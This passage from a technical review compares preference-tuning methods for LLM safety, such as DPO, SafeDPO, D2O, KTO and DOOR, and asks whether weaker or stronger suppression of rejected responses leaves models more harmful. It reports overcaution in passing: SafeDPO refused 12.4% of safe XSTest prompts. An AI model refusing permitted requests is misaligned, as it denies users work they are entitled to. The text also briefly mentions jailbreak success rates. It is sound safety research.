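Neither Yang and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues measured harmful outputs, and Cai and colleagues evaluated only code and mathematics. The benchmarks in these papers measure whether a model answers ordinary questions well, follows formatting instructions and solves problems. The rejected responses in the coding experiments were broken programs. Two models with the same MT-Bench score could differ considerably in how often they explain how to make a weapon. The papers show that pushing rejected responses down less can keep chosen responses likely with little loss of general ability, and that it leaves rejected responses more probable than DPO does. When the rejected responses are dangerous, their higher probability is a reason to expect more harm.

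## The case that weaker suppression leaves models more harmful

Safety training data usually contrast an acceptable answer with a dangerous one. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes such a dataset as prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. If the prompt asks how to break into a parked car, the chosen response might decline and the rejected one might explain how to force the lock. Suppressing the rejected response then acts directly on the behaviour developers most want to remove.

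Weakening that push leaves the recorded instructions more probable than they would be under DPO. Other wordings of the same instructions probably stay more probable too, since pushing one response down less also lowers similar ones less. People sample from the model many times, and each sample is another chance for a harmful answer to appear.

### Repeated sampling

Suppose that harmful answers to some prompt, in any wording, have a total probability of $p$. The chance that at least one appears in $n$ independent samples is

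$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

As a hypothetical example, if a weak push leaves $p$ at 5% and a strong push lowers it to 1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten samples is about 40% after the weak push and about 10% after the strong one.

| Harmful answers per sample | At least one in 10 samples | At least one in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

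If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, someone who asks a hundred times will probably get a harmful one. Keeping that person's chance of success to 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% per answer, which is an argument for suppressing rejected responses strongly long after harmful answers have become rare. Methods like Bounded-DPO let the suppression weaken at that stage.

Two models with the same average rate of harmful output can differ in how often repeated sampling produces a harmful answer. A rate of 5% could mean that every prompt gets a harmful answer one time in twenty, or that one prompt in twenty gets one every time. With ten samples per prompt, about 40% of prompts would get at least one harmful answer in the first case, compared with 5% in the second. A test with one sample per prompt can't distinguish the two cases. The calculation assumes random sampling. If a developer sets the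 model to pick the most probable token at every step, asking the same question again returns the same answer.

### How SafeDPO uses safety labels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, seek the highest reward a model can earn while giving unsafe responses zero probability, which is a stricter goal than DPO's. They assign every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The formula for the best possible model multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is zero for unsafe responses, so the safe ones share all the probability. This works as long as the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability, and a refusal is enough to satisfy that condition.

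With these rewards, a safe response beats an unsafe one in every comparison, even if annotators found the unsafe one more helpful. Kim and colleagues therefore rewrite the preference data using safety labels like those in PKU-SafeRLHF:

- If the chosen response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair leaves the dataset.

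Ordinary DPO on the rewritten pairs is the basic form of SafeDPO. The full version adds an offset $\Delta$. Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ equal 1 when the chosen or rejected response is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m - (h_r - h_c)\,\Delta\big).$$

The offset $\Delta$ is zero when both responses are safe. When the rejected response is unsafe, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta m - \Delta)$, so the reward margin $m$ must reach $\Delta/\beta$ before the loss falls to ordinary DPO's starting value. With $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the settings Kim and colleagues used in their main comparison, that margin is 100 log units.

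The coefficient on both pushes is now $\beta\,\sigma(\Delta - \beta m)$. At the first step, an offset of 10 roughly doubles it, from $0.5\beta$ to almost $\beta$. The effect is larger later in training, as the margin grows. DPO's coefficient falls to half its starting value at a margin of about 11, but with an offset of 10 it doesn't halve until the margin reaches about 100. Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, on a much smaller model, ended with a margin of 14.45, where an offset of 10 would have left both pushes at almost full strength.

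Kim and colleagues prove that the offset doesn't change the best possible model, since that model already gives unsafe responses zero probability. Real training stops well short of that model, so the offset can still matter. *BSO* (2026) criticises the offset as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

### Pushing harder

Kim and colleagues tested the offset on PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. They started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on the same data. They added the offset to SafeDPO and to three versions of ordinary DPO, trained on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels, and on only those helpfulness pairs whose chosen response was safe. Separate models scored one answer per test prompt. Helpfulness is scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness labels scores 10. A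 higher harmlessness score is better.

| Training pairs | Measure | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=2$ | $\Delta=5$ | $\Delta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | Harmful output rate | 61.4% | 56.3% | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| | Harmlessness score | −2.24 | −1.41 | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| | Helpfulness | 10.00 | 9.98 | 9.60 | 9.18 |
| Harmlessness labels | Harmful output rate | 23.2% | 13.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
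| | Harmlessness score | 3.21 | 4.25 | 5.11 | 5.58 |
| | Helpfulness | 1.04 | 1.62 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| Safe chosen responses only | Harmful output rate | 49.5% | 44.0% | 39.5% | 37.9% |
| | Harmlessness score | −0.19 | 0.66 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| | Helpfulness | 9.04 | 8.84 | 8.90 | 8.82 |

Larger offsets reduced harm in all three versions. With harmlessness labels, the harmful output rate fell by almost three quarters and the helpfulness score rose. These results support the case most directly because each row changes only the offset.

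However, the offset sits inside the sigmoid, so it strengthens the upward push on the safe response and the downward push on the unsafe one by the same factor, whereas DPO-Shift and Bounded-DPO change the ratio between them. In the first version, the offset also changes sign for pairs whose labels rank an unsafe response above a safe one, so those pairs have almost no effect on training. At $\Delta = 10$, the coefficient on such a pair starts at about a ten-thousandth of its normal value. Some of the improvement therefore comes from no longer teaching the model to prefer harmful answers.

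The version restricted to safe chosen responses avoids that complication and can also be compared with SafeDPO. The two differ only in how they treat pairs where annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Ordinary DPO in this version discards those pairs, while SafeDPO swaps the chosen and rejected responses. At $\Delta = 10$, SafeDPO had a harmful output rate of 2.8% and a helpfulness score of 4.86. Swapping the pairs instead of discarding them thus lowered the harmful output rate by 35 percentage points, three times the improvement from raising the offset from 0 to 10.

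That gap supports a broad version of the case. Discarding a pair removes all direct downward pressure on its harmful answer, and the pairs that SafeDPO recovers probably include some of the most important harmful answers, the ones that annotators found more useful than the safe alternative. But swapping also pushes up the safe answer, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. It also provides little evidence about halving the downward push on answers that are already in the rejected position.

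SafeDPO itself barely needed the offset, since its harmful output rate was low at every value from 0 to 20. At an offset of 50, helpfulness deteriorated. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a coefficient that stays near its maximum and behaves like the unweighted push that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat "when". By the formula, the coefficient already starts near its maximum with an offset of 10. With an offset of 50, it stays there until the margin is close to 500, so helpfulness probably deteriorates because the push lasts so long.

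The low harmful output rate came with more refusals of safe prompts and fewer helpful answers. On XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, which include questions like how to kill someone in a video game. DPO on harmlessness labels refused 4% of them. In a separate human evaluation on 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, annotators marked 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers as safe and 49.9% as helpful, compared with 43% and 86.8% for the starting model. They were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so a refusal to explain something dangerous could count as unhelpful.

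### Learning from rejected responses alone

SafeDPO relies on a label marking the chosen response as safe. Without such labels, the chosen response may itself be harmful, because an annotator who sees two dangerous answers still has to pick one. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran an automatic classifier on the chosen responses in Anthropic's HH data and PKU-SafeRLHF, and it marked 33.88% as toxic in one dataset and 8.03% in the other. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the chosen response better than the rejected one in only 54% to 56% of cases. DPO pushes up the probability of those toxic responses, which can also make a model more harmful.

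Duan and colleagues therefore discard the chosen responses and keep the human-labelled rejected ones. Deleting the chosen term from the DPO loss would leave

$$-\log\sigma(-\beta a_r) = \log\big(1 + e^{\beta a_r}\big),$$

which falls for as long as training makes the rejected response less probable. Nothing in it keeps the rest of the model intact, and Duan and colleagues warn that minimising it makes a language model useless. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), fills the gap with $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ that the model generates itself:

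$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{-}(y_i\mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{+}(y_r\mid x)}\Big).$$

The loss uses two reference models, a more harmful one, $\pi_-$, such as the model before any safety training, and a more helpful one, $\pi_+$, such as the model from the previous pass over the data. Training lowers the probability of the rejected response and raises the average log-probability of the generated responses, which anchors the model to ordinary text. If one of ten generated responses is harmful, it gets only a tenth of the upward push. A separate weight, $\alpha$, controls how hard the loss pushes on the rejected response compared with the generated ones.

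The 2024 experiments trained Alpaca-7B on 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Lower harmfulness scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

| Method | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no further training | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Pushing rejected responses down, no anchor | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Imitating chosen responses only | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| IPO | 0.55 | −12.21 | 24.4% |
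| SLiC-HF | −1.40 | −12.61 | 39.3% |
| DPO | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO with generated chosen responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

D2O had the lowest harmfulness score. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was almost the same as Alpaca's (38.66% versus 38.61%), but its helpfulness score was lower. The reward models that scored harmfulness and helpfulness were also trained on SafeRLHF data, which may favour methods that fit that dataset closely.

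The DPO variant in the second-to-last row used the same human-rejected and generated responses as D2O. It lowered the harmfulness score by 1.95 compared with ordinary DPO, and switching to D2O's loss lowered it by another 1.30. Replacing the chosen responses therefore accounts for 60% of the total improvement. Some of the generated responses came from prompts with added moral instructions, which probably made them safer than the chosen responses they replaced.

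Only pushing down rejected responses barely reduced harmfulness. Imitating the chosen responses reduced it somewhat, and DPO, which does both, reduced it more. IPO, which stops widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses at a finite margin, left the model more harmful than DPO did, as expected if weaker suppression is more harmful. But SLiC-HF, which also stops at a finite margin and adds an imitation term, had a better harmfulness score than DPO. The methods' harmfulness ranking therefore doesn't match how persistently they push down rejected responses.

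### KTO's separate weights

Some methods let developers choose how much more the bad examples count. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss for single responses with a label of desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people typically feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If $a$ is the log-probability that a response has gained over the reference model, and $z$ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted, the losses are

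$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(a - z))\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - a))\big]$$

for desirable and undesirable responses. Raising $\lambda_U$ strengthens the push on undesirable responses without touching the push on desirable ones, which makes it a cleaner control than SafeDPO's offset.

Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are their weights. If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one and $\lambda_U = 1$, this means setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They suggest that producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. For tasks where avoiding the worst outcomes is more important, such as preventing toxicity, they write that giving undesirable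 examples the larger total weight "may work better".

The recommended range is advice based on experiments that measured knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, not harm. They do give an idea of how much unequal weights can reduce performance. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With equal weights, it scored 53.5% on GSM8K and 52.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Doubling the weight of undesirable examples lowered the scores to 47.0% and 30.5%, while doubling the weight of desirable examples instead lowered them to 43.0% and 45.3%.

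KTO worked better with double weight on undesirable examples than DPO-Shift did with a push only 5% stronger than DPO's, which soon produced unreadable text. This is probably because each KTO loss flattens out at a minimum of zero, so training can't keep lowering it by making every response less probable. But the loss also flattens for examples that are very hard to learn, where KTO's push nearly vanishes. KTO could therefore fail to suppress a harmful response that the model has become very likely to produce, whereas DPO pushes hardest against such responses.

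### What the push on bad responses adds to learning

Many language-model developers could avoid the difficulties of suppression by training only on good answers. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared several training methods on small illustrative problems and full-scale language models. Methods that lowered the likelihood of certain responses, or that learned from answers the model generated during training, generally did better than methods that only raised the likelihood of answers in a fixed dataset.

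Tajwar and colleagues explain both advantages in terms of mode-seeking objectives. Imitation rewards a model for giving some probability to every answer in the data, and it doesn't directly penalise probability placed elsewhere. A mode-seeking objective rewards concentrating probability on the best answers and moving it away from the rest. If a model gives 60% to good answers, 30% to mediocre ones and 10% to harmful ones, penalising the harmful answers lowers that 10% directly, whereas imitation lowers it only as the good answers gain probability.

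*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) found the same contrast in safety training. It trained a small add-on to make an existing model behave like a safer version of itself, using the safer model's answers as chosen responses and the original model's as rejected ones. Training the add-on only to imitate the safe answers kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little. DPO alone made the model safer but its text worse. Imitation followed by DPO produced answers that were both fluent and safe.

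These results are good evidence that some suppression of rejected responses is worthwhile. But they compare suppression with no suppression, and most of the methods in dispute still suppress rejected responses. DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$ retains 95% of DPO's relative suppression, and nothing in these comparisons suggests that the 5% it removes would prevent much harm.

### A reply based on total probability

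Defenders of weaker suppression can answer the sampling argument by pointing out that probabilities sum to one, so a model can become less harmful by giving more probability to safe answers, whether or not the loss directly pushes harmful ones down. Suppose that safe answers to a dangerous prompt start with a total probability of 70%. If a method with weak suppression raises that total to 99%, all harmful answers together, however they are worded, have a probability of at most 1%. Stronger suppression might make the harmful answer in the data a thousand times less probable but leave safe answers at 70%, and some of the remaining 30% could go to harmful answers that are not in the data.

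Using 5% and 1% in the sampling example is therefore circular. Weaker suppression of one recorded response implies a higher total probability of harmful answers only if safe answers gain no more probability than they would under DPO, and the weaker-suppression methods are designed largely to help the chosen response gain more.

Balancing training between preferred and rejected responses may even make models safer. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models become less safe when they learn the two responses in a pair unevenly. Their method adjusts how strongly the model is trained on each response according to mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. They report better safety than competing methods and competitive general ability. This suggests that the strongest possible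 suppression of rejected responses isn't the safest, although adjusting the balance isn't the same as weakening suppression.

The reply depends on the chosen responses being safe and on the gain from one recorded refusal carrying over to other refusals. In data like those that worried Duan and colleagues, some chosen responses may be toxic, so supporting them could make toxic answers more likely. The reply may also fail for prompts unlike any in the training data, because the model has learned no particular safe answer to them.

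An experiment could settle much of this by training the same model several times on SafeDPO's relabelled pairs, changing only DPO-Shift's $f$ between runs. It would count harmful answers over many samples per prompt, as well as refusals of harmless requests. Yang and colleagues varied $f$ but did not count harmful outputs. Kim and colleagues did count them, but the offset they varied strengthens both the push toward chosen responses and the push away from rejected ones.

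## The case that strong suppression is the greater danger

Suppose someone asks a model for help with a serious crime, and the preference dataset has a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. Before preference tuning, the model refuses with probability 0.6, gives the rejected answer with probability 0.1, and gives some other harmful answer with probability 0.3. For simplicity, this example treats all refusals as the same response.

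Training could move the probability of the refusal to 0.3, the recorded answer to 0.001 and the other harmful answers to 0.699. The refusal is then half as likely as before and the recorded answer a hundredth as likely, so the reward margin is $\log 50$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.517, while the total probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The loss would be the same if the refusal rose to 0.9 and the recorded answer fell to 0.003, but the total probability of a harmful answer would then fall to 0.1. The sampling argument for strong suppression assumes something like this second outcome.

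Weaker suppression doesn't always prevent the first outcome. If DPO-Shift halves the rejected term, its loss still falls to 0.616. DPOP's loss falls to 0.671 because the hundredfold drop in the recorded answer outweighs the penalty for losing refusals. The loss rises very slightly under Bounded-DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ and rises to 0.728 under MinorDPO, because both methods limit how much suppressing one answer can make up for losing refusals.

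### One-word answers

Razin and colleagues looked for this kind of shift in about the simplest setting possible, a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They first fine-tuned three open models on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly picked prompt. They repeated the DPO run with ten prompts for each pair of words.

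| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in chosen probability | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

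The chosen word lost probability with every pair. When the two words had opposite meanings, mostly variants of the chosen word gained probability, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning gained too. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to large datasets, limited model capacity or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. Here it occurred with a single training prompt, so a large dataset isn't necessary, and Razin and colleagues found similar falls in models trained without the supervised fine-tuning.

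However, the table lists the largest fall between any two points in a run, and an appendix shows that the worst shifts were temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. After 25 steps, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front of it, which is a separate token, and "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens that had gained the most. In the Llama-3-8B runs, the probability of "Sure" ended up 0.86 higher than at the start. Suppressing one word can therefore make its opposite more likely, but training for all 100 steps would mostly have produced the intended meaning.

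IPO, which aims at a finite margin, didn't reliably prevent the problem. Under IPO, OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while the probabilities of "Yes" and "Sure" rose. In the other two models, the drops were smaller than under DPO, but Razin and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO.

### Why similar responses cause displacement

A language model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding. Each token also has a vector, called its unembedding. The larger the dot product of the two vectors, the more probability the model gives the token. A DPO step on a pair of one-word answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's, so whatever the two words' vectors have in common cancels.

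In an invented example, the first coordinate measures negation and the second measures emphasis. "No" is at $(1, 0)$, "Never" at $(1, 1)$ and "Yes" at $(-1, -0.5)$. "No" minus "Never" is $(0, -1)$, which has no negation component. Moving the hidden embedding in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" and raises the score of "Yes". The same step also adjusts the words' own vectors, which helps "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

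Real models have a similar geometry. In Gemma-2B, Razin and colleagues separated the vector difference between "No" and "Never" into a part along "No", with a length of 0.16, and a part at right angles to it, with a length of 3.14. The part at right angles was longer for all six combinations of model and word pair.

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ be the model's hidden embedding just before the $k$-th token of a response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and add these up over each response:

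$$H_c = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}}, \qquad H_r = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_r|} h_{x,\,y_{r,<k}}.$$

The score is then

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2.$$

If $H_c = (3, 0)$ and $H_r = (4, 1)$, the score is $12 - 9 = 3$. If $H_r$ is $(0, 4)$ instead, the score is $-9$. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

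The formula closely resembles the condition in the analysis of DPO-Shift, where a DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability whenever $g_r\cdot g_c$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$. CHES replaces the gradients $g_c$ and $g_r$ with summed embeddings. This takes little compute, because the model processes each pair only once, but it is an approximation. In the exact expression, every product of two embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because more than 69% were positive on average.

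The approximation worked well in practice. They ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. Without exception, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more probable. An earlier paper had suggested using the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a warning sign, but that number didn't predict displacement.

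CHES depends on length because almost all of the dot products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected response raises the score by adding more terms. For safety data, Razin and colleagues therefore divide the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

### Training models to refuse made them refuse less

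The safety experiment used SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals. Razin and colleagues started with two models that already refused most of these requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model being trained, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. When both answers had the same label, PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, chose the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on about 370 prompts.

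After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. These figures aren't harmful output rates, but the paper lists unsafe prompts that a model refused twice before training and complied with afterwards. The result is striking because the training was meant only to teach refusal and included no helpfulness data that might have pushed the models towards complying.

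For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. In those pairs, DPO raised the probability of one refusal and lowered the probability of the other, so it suppressed safe text. Picking the winner at random gave similar results, so how PairRM ranked the refusals wasn't the cause. If every answer had a 74.4% chance of being a refusal, regardless of the prompt, only about 55% of prompts would get two refusals, so the models evidently refused some prompts nearly every time. They had little left to learn on those prompts.

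Judging by the one-word experiments, pairs with two refusals are dangerous because the responses are very similar. Training on many prompts at once may increase the danger. Razin and colleagues prove, for one-word responses, that a chosen response loses probability when it is the rejected response to another prompt. Stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" probably appear in many chosen responses and many rejected ones.

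They also trained some models on only the pairs with two refusals and others on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop is less surprising for the non-refusal pairs, since they contain no refusals. The drop for the refusal pairs is the clearest evidence that preference tuning can make a model less safe by suppressing responses, even when every response in the dataset is safe.

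The training was also fairly aggressive. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it started, fifty times the rate in their UltraFeedback tests. They don't claim that displacement is always catastrophic, and they note that developers have often used DPO successfully.

### Where the lost probability goes

Displacement makes a model more harmful only if the displaced probability moves to harmful responses. For an ordinary request, such as a recipe, nearly every alternative response is harmless. In mathematics, where most alternatives are wrong, almost any displacement lowers accuracy. The effect is harder to predict for dangerous requests, because both refusals and harmful answers are plausible.

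Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" that sends lost probability to whatever the model already considers most likely. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A gradient step against one option lowers that option's score, and it raises the score of every other option in proportion to its current probability. Here is an example with four options and a large step:

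| Option | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | +0.70 | 80.3% |
| Second | 20% | +0.20 | 13.9% |
| Third | 9% | +0.09 | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The rejected option had only one percentage point to lose, yet the most likely option gained ten. Most of that gain came from the two middle options, which nobody had rejected. Ren and Sutherland find that the effect is worst when the rejected option is already unlikely, which is where DPO keeps pushing its probability down and Bounded-DPO nearly stops. They tracked a range of responses similar to the chosen or rejected ones during DPO training, and none gained probability. They suggest that several DPO variants work better partly because those variants happen to limit this downward push.

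*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, reaches a similar diagnosis. It attributes squeezing to rejected responses that the model already ranks low, which contribute little loss but still get a disproportionately large downward push. On this account, that push needs regulating, but preference tuning isn't inherently flawed.

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. The table above includes only a downward push, whereas DPO also pushes the chosen response up. The upward push lowers every option's score in proportion to its probability, which exactly cancels the squeezing. The net effect is to raise the chosen option's score and lower the rejected option's, as in the table of adjustable scores at the start of the report, where the chosen response could never lose probability. They prove the same result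 for a model whose hidden embeddings stay fixed, so displacement in one-word answers requires the hidden embeddings to change.

The upward and downward pushes cancel less completely in longer responses. Once the two responses differ, the model is continuing different texts, so the pushes act on different predictions. Squeezing could then occur along the rejected response without an equal push to offset it.

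Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* that the most likely output gains probability. According to their theorem, if a DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability, most of the lost probability goes to the most likely output. If the step lowers only the rejected response's probability, the lost probability goes to the chosen response or the most likely output, depending on their starting probabilities and how similar the gradients are.

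They tested this with a single question, 11 × 12, on a very small Qwen model. From 500 sampled answers, they used five correct ones as chosen responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses, leaving out the model's most likely answer. During DPO, the chosen answers became more probable and the rejected ones less probable, but the omitted answer also became more probable. An output can evidently gain probability without appearing in the dataset, even when the chosen responses aren't losing any. However, the paper's main experiments are on reasoning and summarisation, and don't measure safety.

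If lost probability always went to the most likely output, strong suppression would often make a cautious model safer. In the opening example, the refusal was the most likely response, so squeezing would have favoured it. The danger would come from prompts where the model already leaned towards complying. But the two models in the SORRY-Bench experiment refused most requests before training, and they still refused fewer afterwards. Razin and colleagues' theory allows for this, because whether a response gains probability depends on how its embedding lines up with those of the chosen and rejected responses. They admit that this makes it hard to say in general which long responses will gain.

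### Suppressing harm without reinforcing refusal

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* argues that DPO suppresses harmful responses without doing enough to reinforce refusals, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two. As that gap grows, DPO reinforces the refusal less, even if the gap grew only because the harmful response became less likely. Training can therefore largely stop reinforcing refusals before the model refuses reliably.

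This is a fair description of the loss, but the paper overstates how quickly the effect occurs. It says DPO stops raising the safe response once that response has gained slightly more than the harmful one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push falls to half its initial strength only when the safe response's log-probability has gained about 11 nats more than the harmful one's. The push on the harmful response weakens at the same rate, so this can't by itself explain why DPO would suppress harmful responses more than it reinforces safe ones.

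The second criticism is that a DPO step may raise the probability of responses unlike those in the training data, and the loss has no term to discourage this. Prompts can be unfamiliar too, because people can word a dangerous request in many ways and safety datasets are relatively small and mostly in English.

The paper's alternative, DOOR, uses separate terms for refusing and for suppressing harm. With $a_r$ again standing for the log-probability that the harmful response has gained over the reference model, the loss for one pair is

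$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x,\, y_{r,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta a_r).$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the refusal. In part of the training data, the prompt is followed by the first few tokens of a harmful answer, $y_{r,<k}$, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started to give one. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful response. Apart from a constant, it is the DPO loss with the chosen response removed. Duan and colleagues warned that this loss would ruin a model if used alone. DOOR combines it with the refusal term and also trains on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities.

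DOOR pushes the model towards the refusal at full strength throughout training, but its push away from the harmful response weakens as that response becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push away has 54% of its starting strength once the harmful response's log-probability has fallen by 10, and about 1% once it has fallen by 50. DOOR therefore still suppresses harmful answers, but teaching refusal makes up a growing share of the training signal.

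A refined version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "Sorry" or "However". A token's weight is the ratio of its probability under a safer model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power $1/\tau$. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more even. If the safer model is nine times as likely as the reference model to say "Sorry" at a given position, and $\tau = 2$, that token gets a weight of 3. The paper proposes using a DPO-trained model as the safer model, which suggests that DPO does teach something useful about refusing.

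The paper reports that, in experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, DOOR and W-DOOR substantially reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. They also reduced it for kinds of attack absent from the training data. This supports training models directly to refuse, but it is weaker evidence against strong suppression, because DOOR differs from DPO in several ways at once and lowering the probability of harmful responses remains one of its two stated aims.

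### When the responses are clearly different

The evidence from SORRY-Bench may not apply to most safety data, because displacement is worst when the two responses are similar, and a refusal has little in common with a set of dangerous instructions. In their own data, Razin and colleagues found that pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES similarity scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals.

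They also trained the models on human-labelled responses from SORRY-Bench, always pairing a chosen refusal with a rejected non-refusal. The chosen responses became more probable, and refusal rates didn't drop. That run used one-fifth the learning rate of the run on the models' own answers, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits with SafeDPO's experiments, in which pushing harder on pairs of safe and unsafe responses lowered the rate of harmful output.

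Strong suppression of clearly harmful answers therefore seems much less risky than strong suppression of answers that an annotator or reward model merely ranked lower. Developers will find it harder to limit strong suppression to clearly harmful answers when they collect pairs from a model that is already fairly safe, because the better the model gets at refusing, the more of its pairs will contain two refusals. Developers who train in several rounds, each time on fresh answers from the latest model, could run into this problem repeatedly.

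### Filtering the pairs

A developer can also remove the pairs that cause the problem without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores and trained with ordinary DPO at the same learning rate, and refusal rates rose. They got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

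They compared filtering with adding a likelihood term for the chosen response, as in DPO+NLL, while keeping all the pairs. Both prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates by more. One likely reason is that the likelihood term trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including those from pairs in which both answers complied with an unsafe request. Filtering removes most of those pairs.

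Five percent of about 370 pairs is about 18. With the paper's batch size of 32, one pass over them would be a single update, compared with about twelve for the full dataset. Some of the protection may come from doing less training, but that can't explain all of it, because less training alone would have left refusal rates near where they started.

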